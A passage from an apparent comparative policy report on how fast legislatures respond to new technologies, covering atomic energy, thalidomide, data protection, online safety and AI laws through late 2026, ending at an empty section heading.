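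The *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* put a civilian Atomic Energy Commission in charge of both bombs and peaceful uses, as the scientists had wanted. The commission owned all fissionable material and nearly all the plants that could make it, and nobody else could use atomic energy without a licence. Despite the scientists' opposition to secrecy, data on weapons, on making fissionable material and on using it for power stayed secret unless the commission released them. A court could impose the death penalty on someone who leaked such data with intent to injure the United States.

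McMahon's bill of September 1945 already included the government monopoly, and Truman insisted on it in the February letter. For most of the ten months between the May-Johnson bill and the signature, the debate was therefore about who should run the monopoly and how much it should keep secret. The public never had a chance to debate whether to develop atomic energy, because by the time Americans heard of it, their government had built two vast industrial plants and dropped a bomb on Hiroshima.

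### What Congress reversed in 1954

The 1946 Act states in its first section that nobody could yet determine how civilian atomic energy would affect society, and that any legislation would be "subject to revision from time to time". It was also unusually explicit in reserving a later decision for Congress. Once a civilian use became practical, the commission had to report on its likely social, political, economic and international effects. The commission could not license that use until Congress had been in session for 90 days after receiving the report.

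Congress made that later decision through a new Act, which took two months from introduction to signature in the summer of 1954. The Act let private companies build and run reactors under licence, see much of the secret technical data and patent civilian inventions. Walker and Wellock (2010), in *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009*, find that officials acted mostly out of fear that Britain or, worse, the Soviet Union would take the lead in civilian nuclear power, and that a need for electricity had little to do with the decision.

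The new Act left one commission responsible for building weapons, promoting nuclear power and protecting the public from it. Walker and Wellock, historians at the agency that now regulates nuclear power, think these jobs were incompatible. The commission put weapons and promotion first, and people gradually lost confidence in its work on safety. Congress split up the commission in 1974.

### Thalidomide and a bill about drug prices

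The West German company Grünenthal began selling thalidomide as a sedative in 1957, and many pregnant women took it for morning sickness. It caused more than 10,000 birth defects worldwide, according to the Embryo Project Encyclopedia's *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)*. Many of the children had shortened or missing arms and legs. The company withdrew the drug in West Germany in November 1961, after doctors linked it to the defects.

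American pharmacies never sold thalidomide. Under a 1938 law, a company could market a new drug unless the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) acted within 60 days to stop it. Frances Kelsey, an FDA medical officer, refused to approve thalidomide because the evidence of safety was mostly anecdotal. But according to FDA's *Kefauver-Harris Amendments Revolutionized Drug Development*, the American distributor had already given it to about 1,200 doctors for trials. Some 20,000 patients took it, and doctors linked the drug to birth defects in 17 American babies.

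Few Americans knew any of this until July 1962, when *The Washington Post* reported Kelsey's refusal. At a press conference, Kennedy warned people to check their medicine cabinets, and the FDA began a nationwide search for leftover pills.

A drug bill was already before the Senate. Estes Kefauver, who chaired the Senate's antitrust subcommittee, had opened hearings on the drug industry in 1959 because he believed that patients were paying too much and that advertisements misled them. He introduced his bill in 1961, and by June 1962 other senators had cut much of it. After the scandal, Kefauver brought it back with new provisions, drafted by the FDA to prevent another disaster like thalidomide, and Congress passed it unanimously.

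The law required companies to prove through well-controlled studies that a drug worked, to obtain the consent of trial subjects, and to wait for the FDA's approval before selling it. Only some of these requirements had much to do with thalidomide. The rules on consent and approval closed real gaps, but a test of effectiveness would not have stopped thalidomide, because it worked as a sedative. Kelsey had already kept it out of pharmacies using powers the FDA had held since 1938.

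Kefauver had originally wanted to lower drug prices by making companies license their patents to competitors after three years. The crisis saved the parts of his bill that protected patients from bad drugs, but Congress left out the licensing requirement.

### The same disaster in other countries

Other governments faced the same evidence at the same time, and most had more injured children to answer for.

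| Place | Law | Years from November 1961 to adoption | What governed new drugs in the meantime |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Kefauver-Harris Amendments, October 1962 | 0.9 | The 1938 law, enforced by the FDA |
| European Economic Community | Directive 65/65, January 1965 | 3.2 | Each member state's own law |
| Britain | Medicines Act, October 1968 | 6.9 | Voluntary vetting by an expert committee, from 1964 |
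| West Germany | Medicines Act, August 1976 | 14.7 | A 1961 law requiring registration, tightened in 1964 |

The United States was the first to pass a full law, though it had very few thalidomide victims. West Germany had the most victims and was the last to pass one. A 1965 directive required the six countries of the European Economic Community, a forerunner of the EU, to authorise medicines before sale, but West Germany did not fully comply until its 1976 Act, which took effect in 1978.

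Interim arrangements probably explain some of the British delay. Companies agreed to submit new drugs to the expert committee and follow its advice, so ministers could take their time over a statute, just as American guidelines on recombinant DNA made a law seem less necessary. West Germany may have been slow because its parliament had passed the country's first national drug law only months before thalidomide was withdrawn, and passing a second so soon would have meant admitting that the first was inadequate.

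The Americans had both Kefauver's bill and an experienced drug agency with the power to refuse new drugs, which it had just used successfully against thalidomide. The comparison can't show which advantage mattered more, but it does suggest that even a disaster this terrible can, on its own, take years to lead to a law.

### Four conditions for a fast law

In 1984, the American political scientist John Kingdon offered an explanation based on three "streams" that run largely independently: problems that people notice, proposals that specialists develop, and politics, which includes elections and the public mood. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) explains that a proposal can get onto the agenda when the three meet during a brief "policy window". Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) add that attention often shifts to another problem before anyone can design a solution from scratch,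 so the solution may have to exist beforehand. They also write that most windows close before anyone uses them.

Thomas Birkland, another political scientist, studied how sudden focusing events can open such a window. *Agenda Setting and the Policy Process* notes that the effects of these events differ between policy fields. This research suggests four conditions for a fast law: a focusing event, an already drafted text, a sponsor, and weak or divided opposition.

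Hiroshima was a focusing event, although for Americans it was a demonstration of their own power more than a harm they had suffered. Thalidomide fits that description less well, because the injuries built up over several years and the German withdrawal drew little attention in Congress. Congress was moved to act eight months later by a newspaper story about an American heroine and pills that might still be in American homes. An event abroad may therefore draw little response until someone shows people how it affects them.

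The prepared text was decisive for the drug law. Similarly, an earlier drug bill was stuck in Congress from 1933 until a poisonous medicine killed more than 100 people in 1937, and it became law the next year. The American Institute of the History of Pharmacy's *Remembering Pharmacy's Past* observes that tragedies have often led to new drug laws. Because both bills were written before the tragedies, the AI bills already waiting are worth examining for anyone who expects an AI incident to produce a quick law.

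Atomic energy is at least partly a counterexample. The bill prepared in secret failed, and Royall was wrong that a military presence would speed its passage. McMahon's committee wrote the successful bill in about two months. But the secret work had given Congress a starting point, and the later bill kept its independent commission and government control.

Each law's sponsor controlled a committee, so he could call witnesses and keep the subject in the news. Kefauver was also famous, having run for vice president in 1956, but McMahon was a first-term senator, so fame was evidently not essential. In both cases the president also wanted a law, and Truman's change of mind in 1945 did much to defeat the May-Johnson bill.

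In the atomic energy debate, the opposition was divided. The Army had great prestige after the war, but the scientists who had built its most powerful weapon opposed it, and no nuclear industry yet existed to defend itself. The drug industry was strong enough to help cripple Kefauver's bill in June 1962, but the thalidomide scandal then weakened it, and in October no member of Congress voted against the bill. The four conditions therefore overlap, and a legislature that has one may soon acquire another.

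This explanation also risks being circular, because an open policy window is easy to identify after a law has passed, and these two cases were chosen because they were fast. The slow responses to thalidomide in Britain and West Germany are better evidence for the theory, because both countries faced the same event but lacked other conditions the theory requires.

### What speed cost

Debate improved the atomic energy law. If Congress had passed the May-Johnson bill in October 1945, as the administration wanted, it would have held only a day or two of hearings, and military officers might have run the commission. The scientists' protest delayed the law by about nine months. Even so, the debate gave little attention to civilian nuclear power, and Congress had to replace the rules on it eight years after the law passed.

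Secrecy led to a more serious mistake. In 1943 the American and British governments had secretly agreed to share their atomic work, but McMahon's committee never saw the agreement, and the Act cut Britain off from the information it had helped to produce. McMahon later told Winston Churchill that if senators had seen it, "there would have been no McMahon Act". Congress did not restore the exchange until 1958. Secrecy also made it harder to criticise the new system at home. According to Issues in Science and Technology, the FBI and a congressional committee pursued members of the scientists' federation as suspected communists, and officials often refused to show their lawyers the relevant files.

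Carrying out the 1962 law took much longer than passing it. Congress had told the FDA to check whether the drugs it had approved since 1938 on evidence of safety alone were also effective. The agency did not hand the scientific review to the National Academy of Sciences until 1966, and it was still making final decisions on some of the drugs in 1984. According to an FDA brochure, about 40% proved ineffective. Patients kept buying some of these for years after the law passed, although most people thought it had solved the problem.

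The law was signed about three months after Americans became alarmed about thalidomide, though some of its duties took effect only in 1963. The lag is almost three years if counted from Kefauver's first hearings. The law counts as settled because no president or congressional majority has since tried to abolish the requirement that drugs work.

The first binding rules on atomic energy took effect 17 months after Hiroshima, when the commission took over on 1 January 1947. Civilian control of the commission was settled from that date, but Congress overturned the ban on private nuclear power in August 1954. Settled law on commercial use therefore took nine years from Hiroshima, the same as for embryo research in Britain.

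## Laws that followed mass adoption: data protection and online safety

When Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act in 1946, there was no nuclear industry to oppose it and no customers who stood to lose anything. Regulating social media was harder, because most voters used it and the companies behind it were among the richest in the world. Legislatures passed the first personal data laws before mass adoption, when only governments and large organisations owned computers, while the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) came after the internet had reached nearly everyone.

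### The databank debate and the first laws

In 1965 the Social Science Research Council, an American research body, proposed a National Data Center to make federal statistics easier to combine, and President Lyndon Johnson's administration took up the idea. Holt's *60 Years Ago, Congress Warned Us About the Surveillance State. What Happened?* describes how alarmed members of Congress held numerous hearings on it in 1966 and 1967. The outcry ended the plan. According to History News Network, the historian Sarah Igo thinks people were already uneasy about computer records and the plan gave that unease a focus. Public alarm in the United States therefore began no later than 1966.

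The West German state of Hesse passed the first data protection statute in autumn 1970. It covered only the state's own public bodies, and its main novelty was an independent commissioner to supervise them. The lawyer Seidel argues that its drafters took "data protection" literally, to mean keeping the data safe through backups rather than protecting the privacy of the people described. Seidel is not a neutral judge, because he claims credit for the second meaning.

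Sweden passed the first national data protection law in 1973, after a dispute over the 1970 census. Anyone keeping a computer file on people, including a private company, needed permission from a new Data Inspection Board. *The Data Act 1973* (translated by the Data Inspection Board of Sweden, 1973) covered only files kept by automatic processing, so paper records were exempt.

The US Privacy Act of 1974 gave people the right to see and correct the records that federal agencies held on them. *History of the Privacy Act of 1974* (Bushkin and Schaen, 1975) traces the law back to House hearings in 1965 and credits much of its content to a government advisory committee's report. A Senate subcommittee held three days of hearings in June 1974, President Richard Nixon resigned over Watergate in August, and President Gerald Ford signed the law on 31 December. The timing resembles that of the 1962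 drug law, in that a scandal sped up a bill that was largely ready.

Congress had regulated credit bureaus in 1970, but it did not extend the new Act to private companies in general. *Senate Report No. 93-1183* explains that a commission would study their databanks and recommend any changes to the law.

### Why the first laws did not end the debate

Most of these laws dealt with a small number of large computers, often the government's own. They became less adequate as more organisations used computers and exchanged data. Sweden could review files one at a time in 1973, but this became impractical once ordinary offices had their own computers.

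Data protection laws also did not always protect people from the state. West Germany's parliament approved a federal act around the start of 1977, and calls to amend it began almost at once, according to the law firm Reed Smith (2009). A few years later the government planned a census with more than 150 questions. IAPP's *Privacy Law and History* (2013) recounts that many citizens objected, partly because officials would also use the answers to update local registers of residents. In December 1983 the Federal Constitutional Court struck down parts of the census law and recognised people's right to decide how their own data are used. Parliament's first attempt to bring the federal act into line with the ruling ran out of time in 1986, and it did not amend the act until 1990.

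The other weakness was that national laws did not apply to data once it left the country. González Fuster (2014), in *Privacy and the Protection of Personal Data Avant la Lettre*, shows that the early European laws did not even share a name for their subject. In 1981 the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened Convention 108, the first binding treaty on data protection, for signature. It bound only the countries that ratified it. Italy still had no general data protection law in 1989, when the French regulator refused to let the carmaker Fiat send staff records from France to Italy until the company promised by contract to protect them.

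Cases like that were a problem for a single market, and the European Commission proposed a directive the next year. The directive, passed in 1995, required every member state to adopt similar rules, so that none could block transfers to another on privacy grounds. It also restricted transfers to countries outside the EU with inadequate data protection. Member states had until October 1998 to comply, but France did not finish until 2004.

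The Commission proposed the GDPR in January 2012 because national laws still differed and the web had changed what data companies could collect. Parliament and the Council adopted it in April 2016, and it has applied since 25 May 2018. It kept many of the directive's principles. The main changes are that it applies directly in every EU country, covers foreign companies that serve people in the EU, and allows fines of up to 4% of a company's worldwide turnover.

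### The United States in 2026

Congress still has not passed a comprehensive privacy law. *Federal privacy law highly unlikely in 2026* (Quinlan, 2026) describes three recent attempts. Bipartisan bills in 2022 and 2024 never reached a floor vote, and Republicans introduced the SECURE Data Act in April 2026. In September a privacy expert told Quinlan that the chance of passing a comprehensive law before the end of the year was "vanishingly small".

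The main obstacle to a federal privacy law is a dispute over whether it should override state laws. A similar dispute divided supporters of the recombinant DNA bills in 1977. The news agency IANS, in *US Privacy Bill Clash Over AI and Data Protection* (2026), counts 22 state privacy laws. Republicans want one national standard to replace them, while Democrats and privacy groups want to keep the stronger state laws. Some earlier bills failed partly because lawmakers from California and other states would not give up their states' laws. The states acted because Congress had not, and each new state law gives more people something to lose from a federal one.

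On 3 December 2026, Representative April McClain Delaney introduced a bill on how the federal government handles personal data, which is also the subject of the 1974 Act, according to her *Representative April McClain Delaney Introduces Bill to Strengthen Privacy Protections* (2026).

### Online safety in Britain and the EU

In October 2017, the British government published a green paper, a document that sets out early ideas for discussion. It proposed a voluntary code and a levy for social media companies. In a white paper in April 2019, ministers said voluntary action was not enough and proposed a legal duty of care, enforced by a regulator. They published a draft bill in May 2021 and introduced the bill itself in March 2022.

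The hardest question was how to treat legal but harmful material, such as posts encouraging eating disorders. Critics inside the governing party thought that duties on such content would lead companies to censor adults. Ministers paused the bill in July 2022, during a party leadership contest. That winter they removed the duties to protect adult users from this material but kept the protections for children. The Online Safety Act received royal assent on 26 October 2023. Ofcom, the communications regulator, then had to write codes of practice, so the duties on illegal content took effect only in March 2025 and those on protecting children in July 2025.

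The EU's Digital Services Act passed faster. The Commission proposed it in December 2020, ministers gave final approval in October 2022, and it has applied in full since February 2024. The act mostly avoids the question that delayed the British bill. It leaves each country to define illegal content, keeps an older rule that platforms are not liable for such content until they know of it, and focuses on procedures, such as how users can report a post or appeal its removal. The largest platforms must also assess and reduce the wider risks of their services.

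| Law | Bill or proposal | Adopted | Years between | Main duties applied | Years from proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU data protection directive | July 1990 | October 1995 | 5.2 | October 1998 | 8.2 |
| GDPR | January 2012 | April 2016 | 4.3 | May 2018 | 6.3 |
| EU Digital Services Act | December 2020 | October 2022 | 1.8 | February 2024 | 3.2 |
| UK Online Safety Act | March 2022 | October 2023 | 1.6 | July 2025 | 3.4 |
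| Australian minimum age | November 2024 | November 2024 | 8 days | December 2025 | 1.1 |

Once it had a bill, Britain legislated about as fast as the EU. Most of its delay came in the four and a half years between the green paper and the bill.

### Australia's eight days

On 21 November 2024, Australia's government introduced a bill to set a minimum age of 16 for social media accounts. The Senate gave a committee five days to examine it. The committee set the following day as the deadline for submissions, published 107 of them and held one public hearing (Senate Environment and Communications Legislation Committee, 2024). Parliament passed the bill eight days after its introduction (Swinson, Creighton-Selvay and colleagues, *Social media bill rushed through Parliament*, 2024). One of the few amendments stopped platforms from relying on government identity documents unless they also offered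 another way to prove age.

This speed was possible partly because both main parties supported the bill, and because it amended a 2021 online safety law that already had a regulator, the eSafety Commissioner. The bill also left much of the difficult work until later by requiring platforms only to take "reasonable steps" to keep children off. Consultation on what that meant ran from June to August 2025, and the regulator issued its guidance in September. On 21 November, less than three weeks before the law applied, the regulator gave its view of which platforms were covered.

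The results so far are modest. The eSafety Commissioner's *Early days, early insights* (2026) surveyed more than 4,000 parents and children before the restrictions began on 10 December 2025, and about 1,000 of them again three months after that date. The share of children aged 10 to 15 with an account on a restricted platform fell from 52.4% to 42.1%. Half of those who still had an account said the platform had not yet asked them to confirm their age. Few needed a technical workaround to keep it, though 37% had listed their age as 16 or over.

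Children can also watch without an account. The share using social media in any way fell only from 85.9% to 81.5%, according to Xinhua's *Social media use among Australian under-16s falling since ban implemented* (2026). A separate study in the British Medical Journal found that 85% of participants still used restricted platforms. It is unclear how many of them the law covered, because reports differ on their ages. Stanciuc's *Australia's teen social media ban works on paper, less so in practice* (2026) gives 12 to 15, while ABC News' *Australia's highest court hears challenges to social media ban for children* (2026) gives 12 to 17.

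The government responded in June 2026 with a plan to double the maximum fine of 49.5 million Australian dollars. By October it was preparing to sue Meta, TikTok, Snap and YouTube (Stanciuc, *Social media ban*, 2026). In November the High Court heard two cases, brought by Reddit and a campaign group, asking it to strike the law down. Reddit's lawyer called the law a "profound restriction on political debate" (AsiaOne, *Reddit blasts 'inept' Australian social media ban as challenge airs in court*, 2026).

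Enforcement has been slow in Europe too. The Commission issued its first fine under the Digital Services Act, €120 million against X, in December 2025. Two months earlier, Ofcom had fined the American message board 4chan £20,000 for ignoring its requests for information, and 4chan disputed Ofcom's authority to fine it.

### What widespread use does to lawmaking

Companies with many users can afford to take part in every stage of a bill. In 2013 the website LobbyPlag compared amendments to the GDPR with lobbyists' papers and found that members of the European Parliament had copied passages from companies such as Amazon and eBay, sometimes word for word. Members proposed almost 4,000 amendments in all, which took months to work through. But companies don't always want delay. According to Roll Call's *Consent questions raised at data privacy bill hearing* (2026), the witnesses at a June 2026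 House hearing on the SECURE Data Act included a software industry association and a chamber of commerce. Supporters of the bill argued that a single standard would simplify compliance for businesses.

Users also give a company influence over legislation, because it can threaten to withdraw a service they rely on. In early 2023 the messaging services Signal and WhatsApp said they would not weaken their encryption to comply with a power in the Online Safety Bill to make companies scan for images of child abuse, and Signal said it would leave Britain rather than comply. In September a minister told the Lords that Ofcom would not use the power until scanning was technically feasible. The power stayed in the Act, so both sides could claim to have won. Australia's age limit met much less resistance of this kind, probably because the users who lost their accounts were too young to vote and about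 two-thirds of parents supported the restrictions.

When harm is spread thinly across millions of people, experts can reasonably disagree about its size and cause, as they could not with thalidomide. The Parliament of Australia's *Bills Digest No. 39, 2024-25* (2024) notes that some researchers had urged the government to choose an alternative to an age limit. In the survey taken three months after the law took effect, most children reported little or no change in their wellbeing. Opponents could take this as proof that the law was pointless, and supporters as proof that platforms had not yet obeyed it. *Meta Sued in Australia Over Alleged Harm to Children* (De Guzman, 2026) also reports a class action against the company that began in October.

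A popular technology also attracts investment, so it can change while legislators are drafting a bill. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, eight months after British ministers had introduced a bill designed mainly for social media and search engines. A year after the bill became law, Ofcom had to publish a letter explaining which chatbots the Act covered. Technology changed even more while the data protection directive was being made. The Commission proposed the directive before the World Wide Web was open to the public, and the deadline for national laws came a month after Google was incorporated.

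These pressures resemble the entrenchment that Collingridge described, but they don't always slow legislation. The Digital Services Act and the Australian age limit regulated services that nearly everyone used, and both passed faster than the 1995 directive. Widespread use can even speed up legislation, since a large share of voters are parents who see the problem firsthand. Widespread use seems to cause the most delay when a law would take something from adults, or when legislators must define the harm themselves.

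### Whether to stop the count in 1970 or 2018

The lag on data protection, counted from the American hearings of 1966, is four years if it ends with the Hesse law and 52 if it ends with the GDPR. The shorter figure is misleading because it runs from hearings in the United States to a state law in Germany. Sweden took about three years to get from its census dispute to a law that began to take effect in July 1973. The United States took about five years from the 1966 hearings to regulate credit bureaus and nine to bring the Privacy Act into effect, in September 1975.

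The weakness of earlier laws is a poor reason to count the whole period from the 1960s to 2018 as one decision. Those laws did little to restrain the companies that came to hold the most data, partly because the fines were small, but Swedes had enforceable rights for 45 years before the GDPR applied. The debates of the 1960s were also not about online advertising. The GDPR may itself be revised, since the European Commission proposed amending it in November 2025, in a package that also covers AI rules.

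The databank debate is therefore better dated as ending in the 1970s. Countries have since changed the details many times, and Sweden dropped its permission rule in 1998, but no European government has seriously tried to go back to leaving computer files on people unregulated. The GDPR is best measured as a separate decision, which took 6.3 years from proposal to application. The United States still has no federal statute setting general rules for companies 60 years after the alarm over databanks, so its case is censored, meaning that the total time is not yet known.

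The British government was concerned about online safety by October 2017. Narrow rules for video-sharing services based in Britain took effect in November 2020, and the first duties under the Online Safety Act took effect in March 2025, 7.4 years after October 2017. In Australia, children's use of social media was a national political issue by May 2024, when newspapers were campaigning for an age limit and Parliament set up an inquiry into social media. The age limit took effect 19 months later.

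Neither Britain's Online Safety Act nor Australia's age limit for social media can count as settled before 2030. Reform UK, a right-wing party, promised in July 2025 to repeal the British Act. The Australian government must begin a review of the age limit by December 2027.

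## AI law so far: the EU AI Act and faster statutes elsewhere

The EU began preparing a law on AI in 2018, when few voters were worried about the technology. It had similarly written its first GMO rules before the crops arrived. The last main duties of its AI Act will not apply until August 2028. China and several American states began work on their AI laws later than the EU but finished sooner.

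The Act sorts AI systems mainly by their use. It bans a few uses, such as scoring people on their social behaviour. Before companies sell a system for a "high-risk" use, such as ranking job applicants, they must control the risks, keep records and arrange human oversight. Most other systems face light requirements or none.

### Ten years in three parts

In June 2018 the European Commission appointed 52 experts from companies, universities and campaign groups to advise it on AI. They published non-binding ethics guidelines in April 2019. Ursula von der Leyen, who became the Commission's president that December, had promised legislation within her first 100 days in office. The Commission published a white paper instead, and proposed the law 14 months later.

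| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| June 2018 | The Commission appoints the expert group |
| April 2019 | The group publishes its ethics guidelines |
| February 2020 | The Commission publishes a white paper |
| 21 April 2021 | The Commission proposes the Act |
| 6 December 2022 | The Council agrees its position |
| 14 June 2023 | Parliament adopts its position |
| 9 December 2023 | Negotiators reach a political agreement |
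| 1 August 2024 | The Act enters into force |
| 2 February 2025 | The bans apply |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties on general-purpose models apply |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties on stand-alone high-risk systems apply (originally August 2026) |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties on high-risk systems built into products apply (originally August 2027) |

*Council's Common Position on Artificial Intelligence Act* (Pingen, 2023) traces the AI Act proposal back to the white paper. The Council of the EU's *Timeline artificial intelligence* confirms the dates of the Council's position and the political agreement.

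The AI Act took 2.9 years to prepare and 3.3 years to negotiate (from the proposal to entry into force), and its application will take four. Negotiation was only about a third of the total and not unusually slow. The regulation on gene-edited plants took about as long to adopt, and the GDPR took a year longer. The European elections of June 2024 sped up the AI Act's negotiation, because negotiators wanted to finish before Parliament dissolved.

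### A new chapter after ChatGPT

The 2021 proposal depended on knowing what a system was for. But a general-purpose model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, can write a poem or rank job applicants. Under the proposal, most duties would have fallen on the company that put the model to a high-risk use, even if that company knew little about how the developer had trained the model.

National governments had noticed this problem before the public did. The Council adopted its position six days after ChatGPT's release, and Digital Policy Alert's *Adopted Council general approach on AI Act including local operations requirement* notes that the text already had a new title on general-purpose AI. But the Council left the Commission to decide later on the difficult question of how the high-risk duties would apply to such systems.

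ChatGPT's popularity made that postponement hard to defend. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a study by the American think tank CSIS, says the EU "scrambled" to adapt the Act to generative models. Parliament's June 2023 version would have required the developers of these models to reduce foreseeable risks and publish a summary of the copyrighted material in their training data. In November, France, Germany and Italy argued for codes of conduct instead of binding duties, partly to protect young European AI companies. Negotiators settled the matter in December, in a final round of talks that lasted more than 37 hours, according to Agence Europe.

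Under the compromise, every developer of a general-purpose model must document it, give information to companies that build on it and summarise its training data. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 calculations (ten trillion trillion) poses a "systemic risk". The developer of such a model must also test it for serious dangers, reduce them and report incidents. Much of the detail went into a voluntary code of practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, three weeks before the duties began.

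The political agreement on the chapter came a year and nine days after ChatGPT's release. It could come that quickly because a bill was already before Parliament when the public took an interest, as Kefauver's drug bill was before the Senate when Americans learned about thalidomide. A separate proposal would have needed its own consultation first and would almost certainly not have passed before the 2024 elections.

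The GMO directives had run into trouble by regulating the method of production. The draft AI Act regulated uses instead, but then general-purpose AI arrived, which has no fixed use. Legislators had to return to the subject in both cases.

### The delay of 2026

The Commission proposed postponing the high-risk duties on 19 November 2025, according to a Parliament statement reproduced in PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act*, or on 17 November, according to the Council's announcement. The main reason was that the technical standards, which the Commission had requested by April 2025, were late. The Act requires a high-risk system to be suitably accurate, for example, but does not explain how to measure accuracy. European standards bodies are writing the detailed instructions, and the law presumes that a company that follows them complies.

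The Commission wanted the duties to start once the standards were available, or by a set date at the latest. Parliament and the ministers preferred fixed dates. Parliament adopted its position on 26 March 2026 by 569 votes to 45, with 23 abstentions, as the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2026) reports. It approved the final text in June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to a summary by the European Parliament. The final text also removed machinery from the Act's direct scope, so some members may have abstained for reasons other than the delay.

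Ministers adopted the amendment on 29 June 2026, five weeks before the first high-risk duties were due to start (Council of the EU, *Voting result*, 2026). The process took just over seven months. The legislators gave the new dates "utmost priority", according to the Council's announcement, which the EU's diplomatic service republished (EEAS, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

Digital-rights groups opposed the delay. They could point out that standards only make compliance easier, and that the Act's duties do not legally depend on them. Delay also increases the number of exempt systems, because a high-risk system already on sale when the duties begin is generally exempt until its maker significantly changes the design. Supporters of the delay replied that companies would otherwise have had to guess what the law required, and that wrong guesses would have hurt small firms most.

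Both sides have a point, but the supporters' argument justifies a delay only until the standards are ready. Because the dates are fixed, the duties may start much later than that, or again too early. Many of the people who write the standards also work for the companies that will have to follow them, so a law that relies on such standards gives industry some influence over when it takes effect, even if nobody is stalling on purpose.

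Under the amended Act, new systems that generate text, sound or images still had to mark their output in a machine-readable way from 2 August 2026. Older systems had until 2 December, according to Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026). The amendment also banned, from December, AI systems that produce sexual images of real people without their consent. Like the British ban on commercial surrogacy agencies in 1985, this ban passed quickly because hardly anyone would defend the practice.

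Postponing the dates left the Act's central rules in place, so it does not count as an attempt to overturn the law. But it does delay when the law could count as settled. Under the five-year test, the high-risk duties cannot qualify before December 2032.

### Quicker laws in China and the American states

China's internet regulator published draft rules on generative AI on 11 April 2023 and took comments for a month. The final Interim Measures came out in July and took effect on 15 August, less than nine months after ChatGPT's release. They make companies responsible for what their services produce. Services that could influence public opinion must also undergo a security assessment and register their algorithms with the regulator. In practice, officials have used these requirements to decide which chatbots may launch.

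The regulator and six other agencies issued the measures under existing statutes on cybersecurity and data, so no legislature had to vote. After the consultation, they dropped or softened some of the draft's requirements and exempted research that companies do not offer to the public. The case shows how fast a government with broad delegated powers can act, but it is weak evidence of how long an elected parliament would need.

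California is a better comparison. In February 2024 the state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, a bill on models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required developers to be able to shut such a model down completely, and barred them from releasing one that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or similar harm. The legislature passed the bill in August. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September, objecting that it singled out models by their size and cost instead of by how people would use them.

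Newsom asked a group of academics for advice, and Wiener wrote a lighter bill, SB 53, which Newsom signed exactly a year after the veto. Since January 2026 it has required large developers to publish their safety frameworks, report serious incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers, but it does not ban them from releasing a dangerous model.

New York followed a similar course. Its legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after negotiating changes that removed the ban. From January 2027, developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours (The Paypers, 2026, *New York RAISE Act*). Illinois went a little further with SB 315, signed in July 2026. *Illinois Raises the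 Bar on Frontier AI*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026), describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028.

CSIS sees signs of a consensus forming around published safety frameworks. It partly reflects what governors were willing to sign, since the California and New York legislatures had both voted for bills that required more.

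The California legislature passed SB 1047 in under seven months, slightly faster than SB 53, even though SB 1047 had stricter rules. Light requirements alone therefore don't explain why the state laws passed quickly. The governor vetoed SB 1047 because of its stricter rules. SB 53 benefited from the debate over SB 1047, so California's decision is better counted from February 2024 to September 2025, about 20 months.

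### Congress in December 2026

Congress has not passed a law on the most advanced models. Interest rose after Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unusual hacking abilities, in April 2026. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) describes a "remarkable shift" in the policy debate after the announcement.

On 4 June Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released the draft Great American AI Act. It would have blocked, for three years, state laws on the development of AI models (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026; Future of Privacy Forum, *Frontier AI Goes Federal*). Bullock thought the draft was the best federal framework yet proposed, but harmful overall because of this provision.

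Seven weeks later the two sponsors introduced the core of the draft as the FRONTIER Act. The LessWrong post *Congress moves at tech pace* called that fast for Congress on any subject. The bill required risk frameworks, independent audits and incident reports. Its sponsors wanted uniform standards to avoid a patchwork of state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

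*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three main proposals that existed by early December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

| Proposal | Main sponsors | Who would test models | What it would decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Trahan | Independent organisations | No binding federal safety standards, but a power to block dangerous models |
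| MONITOR Act | Senator Adam Schiff | Independent organisations | Every advanced model would need approval before release |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy | Government evaluators inside the companies | Models would have to meet government safety standards, and officials could limit how fast capabilities grow |

None of the three proposals would override stronger state laws. Disputes over whether federal law should do so helped defeat the recombinant DNA bills and several privacy bills, so dropping the override removes one obstacle. It may create another, because Obernolte has not joined the revised FRONTIER Act, and companies that wanted a single national standard now have less reason to support a federal law. Maloy is the only Republican sponsoring any of the current proposals.

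The sponsors will also almost certainly have to start again, because the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027 and unfinished bills lapse with it. Beyer was still asking experts for comments on 19 November, when the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs published *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). The SAFE AI Act would give the commerce secretary emergency powers almost at once, but most of its other measures would not take effect for 18 months. Even if Congress had passed it on 2 December, the day the sponsors released the text, those measures would have started only in June 2028.

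Meanwhile, the White House runs its own interim regime. In July it began deciding which companies could use the newest models, according to two people quoted in *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), although an official denied that it approves releases. In August it finalised a voluntary framework for testing models, but had not published it when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) appeared. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls the result a "de facto" licensing system and says it is unclear which models the framework covers.

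Such a system can reduce the pressure for a statute, as the NIH guidelines did. But the public could read and comment on those guidelines, while citizens have not seen this system's conditions and cannot judge them, so the system does not amount to democratic authorization.

### Regulating conduct and authorizing development

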